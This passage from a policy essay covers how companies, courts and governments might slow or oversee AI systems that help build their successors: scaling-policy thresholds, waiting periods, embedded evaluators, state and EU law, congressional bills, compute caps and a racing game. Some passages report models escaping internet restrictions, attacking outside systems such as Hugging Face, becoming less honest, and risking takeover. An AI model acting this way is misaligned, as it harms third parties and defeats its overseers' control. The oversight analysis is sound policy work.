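In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its study three days later. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate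 of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in its documentation that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it wasn't sure. The two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy sensibly allows Anthropic to rely on expectations. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when the company built its current models, so if it waited for them, it would always act late.

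METR and Anthropic had data with which to assess whether the company had crossed the threshold by July. METR's view, based on such data, was that it plausibly had, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The November decision, by contrast, rests on forecasts, and Anthropic had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's study. The public knows that Anthropic expects progress to double, but not which models it has in mind or when it expects them. On 5 November, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy.

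The practical consequences are modest. Anthropic now has to carry out the four plans it had set for itself, and had already made progress on some of them. It had launched its security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met its goal for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal covered only the filters that stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

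The policy does contain a duty to delay, but it applies in only two situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

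In the case between these, several companies are close to the threshold and at least one of them is careless, or nobody can tell how close or how careful they are. The policy doesn't require a delay in this case, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one. This is probably the most likely case, and it may well describe the present, since Anthropic would find it hard to show that OpenAI is far behind or that every rival is safe.

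Anthropic could also argue that the outside review tied to the threshold does not yet apply, because the policy requires one only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports anyway. As a further check, at least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the full text of each risk report, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

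### Anthropic's voluntary limits

On 30 November, Amodei announced two limits that go further than the policy. One is a waiting period of the kind he wants the law to impose. It lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. In the same essay, he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

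A two-week wait has little effect at the present pace, but it would have a large one if models succeeded each other very quickly. If each generation takes *T* days to build and must then wait *w* days before it can help with the next, a company can complete at most 365/(*T* + *w*) generations a year. The table shows the effect of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

| Days to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait |
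|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 |

A company following the rule could complete at most 26 generations a year, however fast the models became. This is what Amodei means when he says that a waiting period would prevent the process "from accelerating out of control". The calculation assumes that each generation needs the one before it, but older models keep working during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller. If Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing a new model anyway, the rule adds no delay. The rule also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

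The second limit is the delay to pretraining. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were, but many would presumably have remained if the company had started on time, which is a fairly good argument for waiting.

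Anthropic has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and recently paused the general release of new ones. All of these choices delayed a newly listed company, and they show that it can slow down without being forced to. It is just as free to reverse them. Amodei describes the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise.

### Evaluators who can report but not veto

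A voluntary limit is more useful if somebody outside the company can check whether the company is keeping it. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside some banks.

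Anthropic set out its terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff members have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On the day Amodei made his promise, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the people who did the work. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will mainly look for ways to monitor and debug training runs.

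The terms for interviews are stricter than those for documents. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep the substance of a concern out of the report if a worried employee is the only source.

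Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations good choices, but he thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman pledged. Each assessor has a defined project and receives what that project needs, whereas an employee can come across a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the original idea.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can impose penalties and restrict the bank's business, but METR has no such authority behind it. Its influence depends on whether customers, investors, employees or politicians react to what it publishes. If a report appears after a model has spent months working on its successor, it comes too late for them to prevent that work.

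### The case for leaving it to the developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Only Anthropic has its full forecasts, and OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the model before it. An outside authority would have to learn most of this from the company, which might have trained a new model by the time the authority understood the current one.

Companies can also act quickly, and they control the machines. When an agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused its training within days. A public authority would have needed to hear about the escape, investigate and issue an order, and OpenAI's engineers would still have had to carry it out. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if the company came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

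Amodei argues more broadly that a careful company can improve its rivals, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Some independent evidence supports this. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Anthropic's revisions, credits its first policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and with shaping state laws in California and New York. Altman's pledge on evaluators also came hours after Amodei's. But OpenAI's version was weaker, and the companies have copied each other's exceptions for competition as well as safeguards.

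### The case against

The most obvious objection is that the people who decide have a lot of money at stake. Observer reports that Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It can hardly meet such bills unless its models keep improving and customers keep buying them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic makes self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. If he is right, Amodei is asking for legal restraints on self-improvement while telling investors that the company needs it.

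The founders' voting control helps somewhat, since investors can't force them to go faster. The founders have also given up revenue by delaying models. But they own much of the company, and they believe that Anthropic does more good when it leads the field. Even if that belief is sincere, they may be poor judges of when the company should stop.

Commercial pressure would matter less if the rules were hard to change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust cannot veto a change, although it chooses most of the board. The company must publish each new version of the rules by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can object to it but cannot block it.

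The people who bear the risk also have no part in these decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the attack on Hugging Face was like a new airplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. OpenAI seems to accept that the public should have a say in the most serious decision, whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement. In September it wrote that this decision must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today, but none of the four stages in its framework provides for such a choice.

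### What company law already requires of boards

Defenders of the present system can reply that directors are less free than this suggests. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. The rule comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, and for years shareholder suits based on it almost never got past the early stages. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX.

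Control over its models is as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. A board that never heard about escapes from test environments, or that ignored repeated warnings from its evaluators, could face the same kind of suit. The threat of a suit gives directors a personal reason to ask for the risk reports and read them. It also makes the evaluators more useful, because their published warnings are evidence of what the board knew.

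But the duty mainly requires directors to try to oversee the risk. If they receive a report, discuss it properly and decide to go ahead, they have probably met that duty, even if they chose badly. Courts also usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

Directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so members of the public can't enforce it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In Delaware, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government could have used these rules against OpenAI's directors unless they owned shares in OpenAI.

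## What governments can require or forbid

Governments can impose duties on a company no matter who owns its shares. So far, few of those duties limit what an AI company may build. As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to ask permission before it trains a frontier model or uses one to develop a successor. The binding laws mostly require companies to write down how they manage risk and to report certain accidents.

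### What binding law covers

California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models. The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
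| Training | Only through the company's own published framework | Much as in California | Yes, if the company goes on to sell the model in Europe |
| Internal use | Yes, by name | Much as in California | Probably, but the question is open |
| Disclosure | A public framework, a report on each new model, and private summaries of the risks of internal use | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | A report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards |
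| Power to stop a model | None | None | The European Commission can have it withdrawn from the European market |

SB 53 lets California enforce a company's own safety rules. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. But the company writes the framework, and Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking the better-known policy would therefore not necessarily break the law.

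The duty to report accidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's law also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, the only provision in either state's legislation that could have kept a model from being used, was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

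Whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company is harder to say. SB 53 mentions internal use expressly and the AI Act does not, as Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The argument that the Act covers it anyway has four steps:

1. The Act applies to an AI system once a company puts it into service, and the definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union.
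2. For a general-purpose model, as opposed to a system built around one, the duties begin only when the company places it on the market.
3. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service.
4. A model that does research needs tools, code and computing power, so in practice it is part of a larger system. Using it internally would therefore bring it under the Act.

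Several exceptions could undo this. The same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to any product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that building its next product is inessential, though that would be hard to argue. The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. If making better models counted as scientific research, the Act would not cover self-improvement at all.

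Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the Act treats "product-oriented" research differently. Pistillo bases the boundary on the EU's rules on chemicals, where scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research can extend to improving production in a full-size plant. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the company's training methods. This reading is sensible, but its key distinction comes from a law about a different industry, and a court might not accept it.

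Another exception covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. It seems to leave a training run outside the Act if the company never uses or sells the result. If the company sells the model in Europe, its duties cover the model's whole life, including development.

The Act's geographic limits may leave a larger gap. A company could keep its newest model away from European staff. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so Pistillo thinks it could apply if an American company shared its model's research results with employees in Europe. A company that did all the work in San Francisco might avoid that provision too.

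A company that used AI to build a successor would have something to disclose when it sold that successor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to evaluate whether a model can automate AI research, describe how they have used it to develop other models, and outline how they plan to use other AI to develop it further over the next six months. They may proceed with development or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Commission can check that judgement by running its own evaluation of the model. It can also fine a company that refuses to restrict or withdraw the model, but withdrawing it from the European market does not stop anyone from using it in California.

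### An accord without legal force

The federal government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new official name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

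1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

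Unlike many laws, the accord covers training as well as release. But it creates no regulatory requirements, and the reports go to the company's board. It also does not set the level of risk that should stop a training run. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

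The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline puts pressure on companies that don't have them yet, but missing it would not be illegal.

The administration does have older powers it can use against a particular model. At the end of June it lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a standoff that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) mention in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they can seriously disrupt a company's business but are a poor way to regulate what a model does inside the company that built it.

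### Three bills in Congress

In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They also asked for independent tests before both internal and external deployment, and no weakening of stronger state laws. Three bills now before Congress or in draft would partly meet these demands. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

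| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Point of decision | When the government finds a model dangerous | Before release, which needs approval | Before internal or external deployment |
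| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | A licence for each advanced model | Safety standards set by the government |
| Limits on self-improvement | None aimed at it directly | None aimed at it directly | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into making them, and required human oversight |

MONITOR would require a company to get a licence to release a model, so a model built only to do research might never need one. SAFE's tests come before internal deployment, which is a much better time to test a self-improving system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing institute, would set SAFE's limits. CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

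FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would not satisfy the coalition's main demand. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would be useful in an emergency but is less suited to a hidden flaw that passes from one model to the next, because the danger would not look imminent.

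SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company like Hugging Face, which has no shares in OpenAI and no contract with it covering such an attack, would then have a clearer claim. Liability works less well for flaws inherited from an earlier model, because a victim would have to show which model had caused the harm, and the earlier model's contribution to the later one's training would be very hard to trace. Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that neither is enough alone.

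A draft bill that Anthropic circulated, and that leaked in September, would have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The department would need an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the draft would have overridden state laws without creating a very strong federal standard in return. Requiring a judge's approval is a good check on arbitrary officials, but it is slow if the model is already working on its successor. By November, Amodei was asking that the government be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as releases, through a well-defined administrative process.

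### A waiting period

Testing individual models does not slow the loop in which AI systems build their successors. The simplest proposal for slowing it is to require a waiting period like Anthropic's. Amodei wants the law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first, let an agency lengthen it, and apply it to models with significantly greater capabilities. A 60-day wait would limit a company to about six successive generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, even if building each one took no time.

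In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time this would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

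These are medians from very wide distributions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and admits this is generous. For the shorter one, Lifland assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

The waiting period delays the earlier milestone by about its own length and the later one by nearly twice that. This would make sense if people still do much of the work before the first milestone, so that a wait mostly postpones the help they get from each new model. Once AI does all the research, each generation depends more heavily on the one before, and the waits add up. In the same modelling, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Which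 models may do research therefore matters much more than when one training run begins.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, suggests that companies do research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get a model before the company used it for research, the reverse of what happens now. A company that expects progress to stay slow should expect the rule to hamper it little, because an older model will be almost as good as a new one. The rule would hamper companies most when progress is fastest, which is also when a delay is most valuable.

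The rule has two weaknesses. First, the word "significantly" could let a company improve its models in many small steps and say that none was large enough to start the clock. Second, older models are not always safer. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding systems, but the later Astra never did. Forcing OpenAI to do its research with Sol would have slowed the company and left the work to a worse-behaved model. An agency could exempt new models with better alignment results, but it would then need to judge those results.

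### A cap on computing power

A cap limits how much computing power companies can use to make models more capable, but leaves them free to use any model. The AI Futures Project's August design would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training models and running AI researchers. Raising the minimum for customers to 100 per cent would amount to a pause on training.

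Safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research because much of the work is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. A company that secretly used computing power set aside for safety to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but have to share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies may leave their best methods out of safety experiments if they have to publish them. The group would start with a 5 per cent minimum and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

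A company could also get around the minimum for customers by paying an outside firm to generate training data and counting the work as customer service, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The August design would forbid both and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to find violations.

How much a cap slows progress depends on whether it covers the AI systems doing the research as well as their experiments. Suppose a company uses half its computing power to make models more capable, and a cap cuts this to a tenth of its total, or a fifth of the former amount. In Greenblatt's formula, progress depends on research computing power to the power of 0.45, which implies that software progress would fall to about 48 per cent of its former speed if only experiments were cut. If AI did nearly all the research and had to run within the same cap, labour would also fall to a fifth,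 and so would progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a gentler policy that slows the growth of computing power. If that growth halves, the length of task that AI can complete would also grow half as fast, doubling every 7.2 months instead of the present 3.6. The model assumes that improving software requires ever more experiments, which rules out a runaway driven by software alone. Its forecast is therefore most reliable if such a runaway is impossible, which is also when a limit on computing power is least urgent.

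Other designs use a price as well as a limit. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on total research computing power with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. It also caps any single training run, in case the company evades the main cap. The tax would suit harms that grow gradually, such as job losses, and the caps would guard against sudden harms.

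### Approval that depends on a safety case

A regulator could instead let each company go as fast as it can show to be safe. The company, or assessors with full access to it, would estimate the risk of its continued operation, and the government would stop work whose estimated risk exceeded a limit. This would limit risk directly. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor would have to stop using that model, whereas a cap on computing power would let the company continue as long as it stayed within its share.

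A hypothetical example from the AI Futures Project shows how difficult such a limit would be. In it, assessors think that, at full speed, the final stretch of progress would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Each of three frontier companies could then run a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight.

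A monthly limit also permits more total risk the longer the process takes. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the combined risk reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months. If the rule stretched the process to three years, the same limit would permit a combined risk of about 66 per cent. A regulator would need to lower the monthly limit as progress slowed, or set one limit for the whole period.

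In August the AI Futures Project ranked a well-run system of this kind as the best option, above caps on computing power. By December it favoured caps for now, and Lifland disagrees with Amodei's emphasis on blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. The August proposal had already made much of the case for caps. An auditor can measure computing power, but estimates of catastrophic risk are subjective, and companies will press assessors to keep them low. A uniform cap also gives officials less opportunity to punish a company they dislike. Lifland adds that disputed judgements about individual models seem unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment.

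The argument for caps is persuasive for the next year or two, because nobody has yet produced a convincing safety case for a model that trains its successor. But caps slow careful and careless companies by the same amount, and most of the delay comes early, when the danger is lower. They would work better alongside a power to halt a particular model than in place of one.

### Why a regulator might not manage it

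All three methods rely on information from the companies. A satellite can count missiles, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are building the next model or handling everyday requests. Anthropic's recent delay has the same problem on a smaller scale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. Anthropic alone will also decide when its security is good enough. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports can be made hard to game if a company decides to do so.

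Unlike a satellite, a government can send inspectors into buildings in its own territory, demand records and punish false statements. A legal right to such access would matter most if a company refused it. The embedded evaluators described earlier show that the access is practical, at least with a willing company.

Inspectors also have to understand what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million and has recruited researchers from leading AI companies. CAISI, its American counterpart, is a smaller unit within the federal standards agency, but it has done useful work. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that, when combined with another attack, let an intruder take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But CAISI depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and it was testing a product rather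 than supervising the company's research.

SAFE would give CAISI a far larger job. Apollo Research is using six people for a four-month assessment at OpenAI. One assessment of that size at each of the five AI developers that signed the accord, excluding Nvidia, would occupy 30 specialists, and a regulator would need to do this work permanently. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say government should build its own expertise now. Without preparation, they argue, it will be impossible to slow automated research in the way they would prefer if that becomes necessary.

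Legislative procedure is slow even when politicians agree. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split a 269-page draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. Amodei also describes political institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares them to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*.

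Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the time horizon METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to more than 850 in that period, or about five months of full-time work. SAFE partly addresses this delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The AI Futures Project likewise suggests starting with a simple temporary pause and moving to more precise rules later.

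It isn't clear that the president could order such a pause under existing law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, but that claim is more about practice than legal authority. A reader's comment on the project's blog argues that no existing statute provides this authority. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to make factories produce more in an emergency, and a court might reject its use to make data centres do less. The commenter adds that an ordinary federal rule takes 12 to 24 months to write, after which a single judge can suspend it. A blog comment is weak authority on the law, but the risk of a long court battle is real, and a new statute would greatly reduce it.

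A new statute needs political support that may not exist. In September Trump called the idea that AI will take over a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after their victory in November. Wiblin thinks they could probably get the four Republican senators they would need to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican members of the House. Wiblin considers this very hard at present, though narrower measures such as whistleblower protection might get that many votes.

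### Objections to regulation, and replies

Dean Ball worries mainly that limits on self-improvement would penalise ordinary research. Companies use AI to fix crashed training jobs, write tests and find security holes, and a rule against using AI to improve AI could cover all of this even where people understand every result. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are also unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm, since it could delay cures for diseases. They prefer to prepare for limits and impose them only if automated research crosses a threshold at which it is likely to pose severe risks.

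A waiting period partly answers Ball's objection, because older models could keep doing all these jobs. But a company would still lose time on harmless work, and its lawyers would have to decide whether repairing a training run counts as improving a model's capabilities. Fist and Khan's approach avoids these problems until a restriction is needed. It depends, however, on somebody noticing that the threshold has been crossed and acting before the loop goes much further, and companies have already found both difficult.

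Others fear that the largest companies will write the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker quotes him as arguing that companies that can afford large legal teams would help write the rules and then shut out everyone else.

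This argument is stronger against some rules than others. Licences tend to favour companies with the staff to obtain them, so MONITOR would need to exempt smaller developers from its requirements. A waiting period most burdens the developer with the best new model, while competitors who are behind can keep working with older ones. Exemptions for small companies, like the revenue threshold in SB 53, also help, but they do not stop a large company from lobbying for definitions that suit its own practices. That is a good reason to publish drafts and let outsiders criticise them, as happened with Anthropic's.

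Le Pogam also points out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. An official could use that power to help a favoured company, or to force a company to serve the government's purposes. Amodei's proposed administrative process and the court in Anthropic's draft bill are both attempts to check that power, as are uniform caps, which leave officials less discretion. Lifland expects many serious problems with letting governments block models, but supports it because the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

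Some critics think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to ban "superintelligence" permanently, and a summary of their bill defines it partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Under a ban, regulators would not need to estimate each model's risk, but they would still have to decide which abilities count and how to test for them, because today's models already exceed most people at some kinds of thinking and fall short at others.

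## Deciding when rivals can go ahead anyway

An American ban would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, and one company's promise does not bind its competitors. Developers often say they carry on because someone else would build the technology if they did not. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reports that Amodei used a version of this argument in January 2026, when he ruled out stronger measures partly because others would go ahead regardless.

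The argument is that a company's restraint would not change what its rivals do, and that once a rival has started, the company adds little harm by joining in. If both claims are true, a company that holds back gives up the benefits and gains no safety. Conitzer offers a simple game that helps to test the two claims.

### Two players and a button

Two players, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start RSI. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1. Each start also does expected damage *r* to both players, so *r* measures the risk in units of the benefit. (This is not the *r* that economists use for research returns.) A player who holds back gets no benefit but still suffers damage *r* if the other starts.

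Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two starts lower each player's result by 2*r*. Starting then changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is below 0.5, both start and both gain. When *r* is above 1, neither should start. Between 0.5 and 1 they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did. The table shows the results at *r* = 0.75, with player A's result first.

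| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

In this version, A gains 0.25 by starting whether or not B starts, so "someone else will" is no reason for A to start.

Conitzer then takes the opposite extreme. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start would then add no damage, because the first had already settled the outcome. At *r* = 1.5 the results are:

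| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A should hold back too, and if B starts, A loses less by also starting. Both outcomes are stable, since neither player can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

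Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the bad outcome, and uses a story to explain how it could happen. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down. A person living there alone would never take the risk, but a tenant whose housemate already burns candles might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suggests that the tenants would most likely reach this point gradually. Both used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops began to sell only large ones, each still expected the other to light them. AI companies may likewise expect one another to pursue RSI because they have always pursued the next improvement.

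The two games need different remedies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by breaking a promise even when the other is certain to keep it, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, a player who is sure the other will hold back wants to hold back too, so good information might be enough. If A thinks that B will start with probability *p*, A loses 1.5*p* on average by holding back and 0.5 for certain by starting. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one third, so A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back. In general the limit on *p* is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the damage divided by the benefit. If the damage were ten times the benefit, A should hold back unless B was more than 90 per cent likely to start.

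Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Suppose a second start adds half as much damage as the first. At *r* = 1.5, A gets −1.25 by joining B and −1.5 by holding back, so it still joins. If the second start added three quarters as much damage, A would get −1.625 by joining and should hold back even though B had started. The two choices are equally bad for A when the second start adds two thirds as much damage, because the extra damage then equals the benefit.

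The argument that someone else will do it therefore changes the decision only when *r* is above 1 and a second start adds less damage than benefit. When *r* is below 1, a self-interested player would start whatever its rivals did. In this model, a company that says it would hold back if its rivals did is admitting that the danger to itself exceeds its potential gain.

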